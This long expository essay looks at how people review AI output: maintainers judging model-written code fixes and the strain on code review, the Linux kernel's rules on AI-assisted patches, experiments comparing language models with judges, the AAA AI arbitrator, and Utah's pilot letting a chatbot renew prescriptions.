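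The researchers recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects and gave them 296 fixes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They did not know which fixes came from models. For each fix, they said whether they would merge it or request changes, and why.

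The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Maintainers disagree about style, and standards may have changed since the original decisions, so it isn't reasonable to expect any model to reach 100%. The researchers divided each model's score by 0.68 to adjust for this. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the tests' scores, compared with 35 points without it, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The newer Anthropic models improved partly by producing fewer fixes that failed the tests and more that a maintainer would reject only for their quality.

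The human fixes had typically been through rounds of comments before the projects merged them, whereas each model had one attempt and no chance to respond. The comparison therefore doesn't show that only people write acceptable fixes, and feedback or better instructions might have repaired many of the rejected ones. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes. On the other hand, the researchers told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, which favoured the models.

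The true gap may be smaller than 24 points, because METR counted every fix that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When the maintainers looked at the 31 failed fixes, which covered 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But 27 problems are too few to rule out a higher rate, and OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject valid fixes more often, at least on the problems that models find hard. Such errors still can't explain why the maintainers turned down so many of the fixes that had passed.

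All of these models are more than a year old, and the average human fix in the sample changed only about 17 lines. Current models probably do better on the same fixes. The difference between the two standards is likely to last, because a maintainer has to keep working with the code after the tests have passed.

### From slower to faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

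METR suggests that the maintainers' verdicts make this result a little less surprising. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, but a developer who cares about a project would have had to rewrite or discard many of those solutions.

The slowdown is no longer a good estimate. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. The raw results suggested that AI saved time, although the uncertainty range included no effect. The researchers thought these results probably underestimated the savings. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others left out tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which may well have been the tasks where AI saves the most time.

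Studying a company's records avoids that problem, because nobody has to give up the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The official measure was merged pull requests per engineer.

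In early 2025, active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, they submitted 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, and kept rising over the following months.

AI may not account for all of the doubling. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months, which removes changes that affected everybody. Their main estimate from this comparison is a 46% increase at the level of use in April 2026. Their other methods gave average effects of adoption from about 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

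The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose. This suggests that developers weren't splitting one change into two, which a public target can encourage. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month, or roughly $19 for each pull request.

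The company's results also help explain why METR found a slowdown. Adopting AI raised output by about 12% in code repositories created before 2022, which could be due to chance, and by 44% in newer ones. METR's developers worked on mature projects that they knew very well. The company had many new repositories and put no limit on spending, so its conditions were close to ideal for AI tools.

### What happened to review

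At this company, other developers normally read a pull request before it is merged. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which works out to about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew by about three quarters, so each reviewer may have faced more than three times as many lines.

The company coped by having people look at a smaller share of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a review by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The totals are easier to see if the company is scaled down to one that used to produce 100 pull requests a month:

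| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

These figures are approximate, but they show that people were reviewing more code than before. The number of reviews with comments grew about as much as the number of reviewers, and He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Each person could apparently do only a fairly fixed amount of careful reading. Nearly all the additional code was approved without comment or went through with no human review. The number of pull requests that no other person had read rose about ninefold.

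An approval without comments may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong or only a glance, and nobody can tell which from the records. In both cases, a named person has approved the change, and the company can truthfully say that a human made the final decision.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, and bug fixes did not become unusually common in the two weeks after somebody merged AI-written code. This is somewhat reassuring, and the AI reviewers may be catching much of what people used to catch. But these measures miss damage that appears slowly, such as code that works today but is very hard to modify next year. They also miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which careful review would be most useful for catching.

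Studies of open-source projects have mixed results on whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny than other code. *On Autopilot?* found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Ideally, newcomers' changes would get more scrutiny, because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

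*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, to below 30%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. Review rates there declined for all code, perhaps because the reviewers were equally busy whichever kind they opened.

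### Why a queue forms

A small example shows why review becomes a problem so suddenly. Suppose that a team has four reviewers, each of whom can check 30 changes a week at half an hour each, so that together they can check 120. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, review times vary randomly and the team works through a single list as if it were one fast reviewer. If v changes arrive each week and the team can check c, the average time between submission and approval, in weeks, is

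1/(c − v)

For a 40-hour week, this gives:

| Changes submitted per week (v) | Average time until approval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 working hours |
| 110 | 4 working hours |
| 115 | 1 working day |
| 119 | 1 working week |
| 120 or more | grows without limit |

When the number of code changes rises 15%, from 100 to 115, everybody waits four times as long for review. At first, the reviewers were idle for a sixth of their review time, and that slack kept the queue short.

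If the team grows as the company did, it will have six reviewers and produce 310 changes a week. The reviewers can check 180 of them, so the queue will grow by 130 a week. After four weeks it will contain 520 changes, which would take all six reviewers nearly three weeks to clear if nobody wrote anything new. A model that wrote code twice as fast would make the queue grow faster.

The team can solve this by adding five reviewers, letting 42% of the changes through without human review, or cutting the average review from 30 minutes to about 17. The company did some of each, adding reviewers, approving more changes silently and, towards the end of the study, starting to send some through AI review and automatic approval. Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from the first human review to merging.

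### More code but fewer additional releases

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and giving users something they want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete increased the number of commits, which are saved sets of edits, by 40%. Adding agents that developers worked with interactively brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

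Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those without AI. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by weak links, the human steps that AI does not speed up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value so far below 1 means that it hardly can. A standard formula from economics gives a feel for it. Let W be the amount of code written and H the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

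(½W⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If W rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite W would raise output by only 26%. Increasing human work by 10% as well brings the gain to 36%, more than any amount of additional code could achieve alone. The equal weights are invented, so the figures are only illustrative, but they are close to the 30% increase in releases.

The human steps include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing the product with customers, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss is due to review. Weak links in production also can't explain why total use stayed flat when more apps came out. People have limited time for apps, and many of the new ones may not have been worth downloading.

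### Who signs for the code

When nobody can read everything closely, it matters more who has promised that a change is sound. The written rules for Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, require a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name on every change to the kernel, the core of the system. With that line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that he or she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

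The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, make sure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant may look for bugs and write fixes, but it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

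The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works. The project's other rules make the signer responsible for the code's quality, and maintainers enforce this mainly by refusing changes and trusting careless people less. The signer is accountable to the other developers but does not promise to compensate users for a crash, because the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows.

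The rules also protect reviewers' time. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* describes that time as scarce and tells contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. If they can't, maintainers may reject the whole submission without a detailed review. For any bug that isn't trivial, an AI assistant must try to write a program that triggers it, then write a fix and test it, and it must state whatever it could not test. These rules move work from the few people who review to the many who submit, and they discourage people from sending quickly generated changes that would take reviewers a long time to check.

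Until recently, contributors also had to disclose their use of AI. The rules in force in September 2026 asked them to add the line "Assisted-by: LLM" to any change that a language model had helped to write, so that maintainers could look at it more closely. In July, the documentation's maintainer, Corbet (2026), had already reported in *coding-assistants* that at least one colleague was removing the line from changes before accepting them.

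LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the line disclosing AI use. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. If the same share of changes involved them, so did about 89% of the changes without the line, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from its absence. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* adds that others left the line out on purpose. A rule like this mostly brings extra scrutiny to contributors who are honest about using language models.

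At a meeting in Prague on 8 October, the leading maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and the current rules omit it. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that the project still needs to set clear expectations about AI even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that contributors should understand their code, whichever tools they used. His position is easier to enforce, since a maintainer can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions but can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a line. But asking questions takes the reviewer's time, and a contributor could get the answers from a model. Under the separate guidelines, contributors should still explain how they made a substantial contribution with a tool.

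Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the maintainers have also introduced an AI review bot called Sashiko, and that developers run several frontier models on each patch to filter out false findings. This adds review capacity, but the models may miss the same problems, and a person still has to sign off on each patch.

A company can set stricter rules than a volunteer project because it employs both the people who write the code and those who review it. He and colleagues recommend that a company decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how much code people review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. As with the X-rays, this means dividing the cases. Correcting a typo on a help page can do little damage, but an error in the code that charges customers' cards can do a lot. If the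 company approves some changes automatically, whoever wrote the rule is accountable for the changes it lets through, like the school official who chose the threshold for cancelling trips.

An organisation could also require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. The author would then be accountable for understanding the code, and the senior engineer for judging whether it was safe to release. A good reason for this rule is that experienced developers are better at finding faults in a model's work. But every AI-assisted change would then have to go through the organisation's few senior engineers, and He and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-assisted programming had already concentrated maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

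By their own figures, senior approval could become a bottleneck. Of the 386 developers whose level they knew, 71 were in the top two engineering grades, staff and principal. If all 386 produced 44 pull requests a month and only those 71 could approve them, each would have to approve about 11 every working day. At half an hour per request, that would take nearly six hours a day, on top of their own work. If the 110 engineers one grade below could also approve changes, each approver would have four to five a day. The company could reduce the load further by requiring senior approval only for code where a mistake would be expensive.

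## Deciding legal cases

A programmer can test code by running it, but a court judgment has no such test. On appeal, a higher court can review the judge's reading of the law, but its answer counts as correct mainly because it has the last word. To compare judges with language models, researchers therefore have to construct cases in which they know what the law requires, or at least which facts it treats as irrelevant. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago took two such cases from earlier experiments with sitting federal judges and gave them to models.

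### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The judges had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision in a war-crimes case, and the briefs concentrated on one simple point of law. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a weak precedent. They also made the defendant more or less sympathetic by varying legally irrelevant details about him.

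Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more to the judges than the defendant's character. But according to a summary quoted in Bownds (2017), in *Decision-making*, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success. They call it a formalist, meaning someone who decides only by applying the legal rules. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and the likely consequences.

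Nobody can say what share of these decisions was correct, because a weak precedent doesn't settle how a case should be decided. The experiment shows only which facts changed the outcome.

### Which state's law applies

The second case does have an answer key. It concerns a car accident with links to several American states, so the court must first decide which state's law to apply. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. In this case, that was the state where both parties lived. A standard leaves more to the person applying it than a rule does. For example, a speed limit is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

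Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented case of this kind. The researchers varied whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the accident had happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.

Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each followed the law:

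| Decision maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. The strong effect of sympathy in the war-crimes case did not reappear, even though this experiment had nearly twice as many judges.

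A judge could score close to 52% either by guessing or by consistently applying one rule. Someone who always chose the law of the state where the accident happened would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, and so score 50%. In a 2023 summary of their experiment, Spamann and Klerman report that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. The two models that scored exactly 50% may have done the same.

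It is less clear how much better the judges did under the rule. According to an abstract of the paper, about 77% of them followed the law in Wyoming and fewer than 50% did in South Dakota. If the two groups were the same size, an overall score of 52% would mean that only about 27% followed the law in South Dakota. A gap that wide would be strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence of this, so one of the percentages probably measures something different.

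### Mistakes or discretion

The simplest reading of these results is that the model is better than the judges at applying the law. Two people with the same case should get the same decision, and GPT-5 would have given them the same one. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's public lecture in April 2026, adds that some of the judges in the choice-of-law case made factual or legal errors.

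Posner and Saran are not convinced that the model is the better judge. They argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a strict rule when it would lead to a bad decision. Standards are also meant to give judges some discretion, so an answer that the researchers marked as wrong may be one the judge was entitled to give. Posner pointed out in his lecture that law students are formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but mainly because students have no experience of witnesses, evidence or trials, rather than because they follow precedent.

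The discretion argument works poorly for the war-crimes case. A court may have good reason to be lenient to a sympathetic defendant when it chooses a sentence, but these judges were deciding a point of law. Such a decision can also affect later defendants, who may be much less sympathetic. The model's behaviour isn't clearly right either. The precedent was weak by design, and a good judge might have given it less weight than GPT-4o did.

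In the choice-of-law case, discretion could explain some of the departures in South Dakota. The place of the accident is one of a state's connections to a dispute, so a judge could argue that it was the most significant. Klerman and Spamann also suggest that some judges were avoiding a cap on damages, perhaps because they thought it unfair to an injured person. But Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion, and they departed from it too. Mercy toward the more sympathetic party doesn't explain the departures either, since sympathy had no measurable effect.

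So the judges' departures were probably a mixture of habit, error and deliberate choice. Researchers could separate these by asking each judge to explain the decision, then having other judges assess whether the explanation falls within the discretion the law allows. A judge who had confused the two states could not give a good explanation.

The experimental conditions also made the judges look worse than they would in court. They worked for less than an hour on an unfamiliar question that a law clerk would normally research for them, and they knew that nobody could appeal. Klerman and Spamann note that the law may do little to constrain judges when there are no appeals or public scrutiny. That is a reason to value appeals and public scrutiny, but it also makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often real judgments follow the law.

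The model's perfect score needs similar caution, because it covers eight versions of a single dispute. The model received settled facts and preselected legal materials, as in a medical vignette. Trial judges often have to decide which of two witnesses is lying, and neither experiment tested that. Both original studies were also public before OpenAI trained GPT-5, so the model might have seen the answer. But GPT-4.1 was also released years after the studies and scored only 50%, so the chance to read about the experiment was evidently not enough for a perfect score.

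### Appointment, reasons and appeal

Even if a model followed the law perfectly in every case, there would still be an argument for leaving the decision to a judge. A court can take away a person's money, home or freedom, and the loser has to accept the result without having agreed to the judge. On this view, judges have that authority partly because voters or the public's representatives chose them, they have to give reasons for their decisions, and the loser can usually ask a higher court to overturn the result.

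Chesterman (2022) objects in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* that using AI to decide cases implies an instrumental view of law, in which the parties are means to an end. A more accurate machine is an improvement if the only purpose of a trial is to produce correct outcomes, but accuracy isn't enough if the court also owes each party a hearing.

The duty to give reasons is a particular problem for language models. They write plausible legal arguments, but Posner doubts that these arguments produced the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, thinks that greater accuracy would not help. Even a system that predicted a good judge's decisions exactly would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and those are not reasons that could justify a ruling to the person who lost.

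Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that American law requires government agencies to give the true reasons for their actions and forbids them to make up plausible ones afterwards. Courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence even when they lack the expertise to judge the decision itself. Caputo is writing about regulating AI, but the same checks could apply to a model that drafts rulings.

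This objection also applies to judges, whose stated reasons can be unreliable. Posner calls the public justification of a ruling the "official story" and says that it often differs from how the judge reached the decision. A judge whose dislike of a defendant changed the outcome would hardly write that in the judgment. Such hidden influences may even be easier to detect in a model, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times, altering only the defendant's character, and see whether the outcome changes. They can't do this with a judge, who would remember the case. The duty to give reasons therefore doesn't clearly favour human judges.

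Appeals provide a better argument against using the same model in every court. When many judges decide similar cases, some get the law wrong in different ways, and higher courts can see from their disagreements where the law is unclear. If every lower court used the same model, they would all make the same mistakes, and nobody might notice. An appeal would be almost worthless if the higher court used that model too.

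Using several models would bring back the disagreement and make the choice of model very important. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five AI systems on the classic question of whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The models were giving advice rather than ruling on a dispute, but the result suggests that a model's advice can be very consistent and still reflect a contestable view of the law. Whoever bought the software for a court would be choosing between such views without having been appointed to do so.

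Posner accepts that some cases are so close that a judge might as well toss a coin. In those cases, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Delay, cost and inconsistency

The argument from legitimacy is strongest when courts work as they should. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, used to deal with complaints that lower courts had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner describes her view that an AI decision maker would make mistakes but, unlike many judges, would have time for all its cases.

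A court that costs too much also fails people who never bring a case. If a builder is owed $10,000 and has a 60% chance of winning, the claim is worth $6,000 on average. It isn't worth suing if that would cost $7,000 that the builder can't recover, but it would be if the cost fell by 35%, to $4,550. Comparing judgments can't measure this benefit, because without the cheaper process there would have been no judgment to compare.

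Inconsistency harms people as well, especially in sentencing, where the length of a prison term can depend on which judge hears the case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from models and judges. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model they tested deviated less from that average than the judges did. The researchers conclude that well-prompted models can come closer than judges to any plausible correct answer.

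A little algebra shows where that conclusion could fail. Let μ be the judges' average sentence, σ their standard deviation, t the right sentence and m the model's sentence. The average squared errors are

- judges: σ² + (μ − t)²
- model: (m − t)²

If the model's sentence equals the judges' average, the model always has the smaller mean squared error, because the judges' sentences vary around that average. But suppose the judges average 24 months with a standard deviation of 6, and the model gives 27. If the right sentence is 24 months, the judges' mean squared error is 36 and the model's is 9. If the right sentence is 12 months, the judges' is 180 and the model's is 225, even though the model is closer to the average than a typical judge is. With these numbers, the model does worse whenever the right sentence is below 19.5 months.

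The conclusion is therefore reasonable if judges are about right as a group, but unsafe if they are all too harsh, or too harsh on one kind of defendant, and the model is a little harsher still. Averaging sentences can't determine what counts as too harsh, because that is a matter of judgment in the economists' sense.

People can also agree to have somebody other than a judge decide their dispute. Businesses do this routinely through arbitration, in which a private decision maker chosen by an agreed procedure issues a ruling. If both sides have freely accepted a model to decide their dispute, it matters much less that no government appointed it. This reasoning doesn't apply to criminal trials, where the defendant hasn't agreed to this, even where the law permits automated decisions. Consent may also mean little if a customer has to accept a company's standard terms to get a phone contract.

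### Human judges and arbitrators with a model's draft

A judge can use a model without giving up any authority. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) discusses "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps control of the reasoning and responsibility for the result. Judges have begun consulting models on smaller questions. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed in writing that he had done so, although the answer did not decide the case.

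*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that models are not yet fit even for such interpretive work. It objects that the results of earlier experiments are brittle and often arbitrary, and it questions whether the methods measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a model might give the same answer about trampolines every time, but that answer might still not reflect what the people who signed the policy meant.

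The American Arbitration Association has gone further by letting a model draft the whole decision. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that its AI arbitrator is available for arbitrations begun after 3 November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. Unless both sides choose it, they get an ordinary arbitration. According to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the association trained the model on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

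American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The model summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check that the summary is accurate.
3. The model analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

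The second step is a sensible safeguard against the failures that McCormack used to see in the lower courts. The parties know their own arguments best, and they can point out an omission before the model decides who wins. But the check covers only what the parties said, so a model could summarise both sides accurately and still misread the contract.

That leaves the legal reasoning and the result to the human arbitrator. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains that the arbitrator edits and challenges the draft, signs the award and remains responsible for it. Formally, the model has no authority to decide. Its influence in practice depends on how carefully arbitrators read, and they see its conclusion before reaching their own. The doctors who worked in that order did well, but they risked accepting a wrong answer they might otherwise have caught.

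The association could measure this by recording how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded. A very low rate could mean that the drafts are excellent or that arbitrators aren't checking them properly, as with silent approvals of code. To tell which, the association could have a second arbitrator decide a random sample of cases without seeing the draft. Careful checking matters more in arbitration than in court, because courts rarely set aside an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

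The results published so far concern speed and cost. In a fact sheet issued in October 2025, before the service opened, the American Arbitration Association (2025) claims savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. These figures can't come from ordinary use, and they don't measure whether the awards are as good as those of an arbitrator working alone. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, mentions a first official case but gives no outcome.

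The requirement that both sides agree also limits how much the service can reduce delay. A company that owes money often benefits from a slow process, and once a dispute has started it can refuse the faster one. The parties could avoid this by choosing the AI arbitrator in the original contract, when neither knows who will later want to delay. But they would be accepting it before they knew what the dispute was about, or whether documents alone would be enough to decide it.

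## Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has agreed to let a chatbot made by Doctronic renew some prescriptions before any doctor has seen the request, once the chatbot has passed a stage of full review. This gives AI more autonomy than the American Arbitration Association does, since a human arbitrator signs every award the association's model drafts. Renewals are a natural place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, so the only question left is whether the patient should keep taking it.

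### What the state waived

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax rules for a company for a limited time so that the state can see how an AI product performs. The agency that regulates the industry must also take part, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescription renewals, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline doctors.

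The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreed procedure. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, even if the doctor never looked at it, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with other clinicians.

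The waiver does not protect Doctronic from lawsuits. Anyone the system harms keeps every legal remedy, and the company must cover the two state agencies' losses if the pilot leads to claims against them.

### How a renewal works

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the pill bottle.
2. The system checks a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
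3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends one for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, labelled as the work of an AI. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can send it back to a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

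The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list also leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This last exclusion isn't strict, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the same memo mentions kidney tests for people on metformin and thyroid tests as useful information for a renewal.

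### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe tests both much stricter and much weaker than this plan. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in phase two.

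The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark. Every month the company must report the numbers of accepted and refused requests, the agreement rates, complaints, and a random selection of cases. It must also report any patient harm it learns about. A final report, due within 30 days of the end, must cover injuries and lawsuits.

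The first five months of results, which Fierce Healthcare describes, come from Doctronic's own doctors. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| System recommends renewal, only a second doctor agrees | 43 |
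| System recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| System refers the case, doctor thinks it was right to | 193 |
| System refers the case, doctor thinks it was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure somewhat overstates agreement, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information, which could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. In about a third of the disputed cases, the second doctor backed the first. That is far more often than if doctors were hesitating at random, so a few of these renewals probably did have something wrong with them.

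The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new stomach ulcer, the doctor reading the conversation would not know about it either. Utah officials point out in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is a good result, but it can't reveal mistakes caused by questions nobody asked. The state has since arranged an outside evaluation.

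After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, with doctors checking renewals first, so these results don't show what happens once they stop doing so.

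### The medical board's objections

The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This is a reasonable answer for phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what comes after it.

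The board's chair, Alan Smith, noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient develops an ulcer. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

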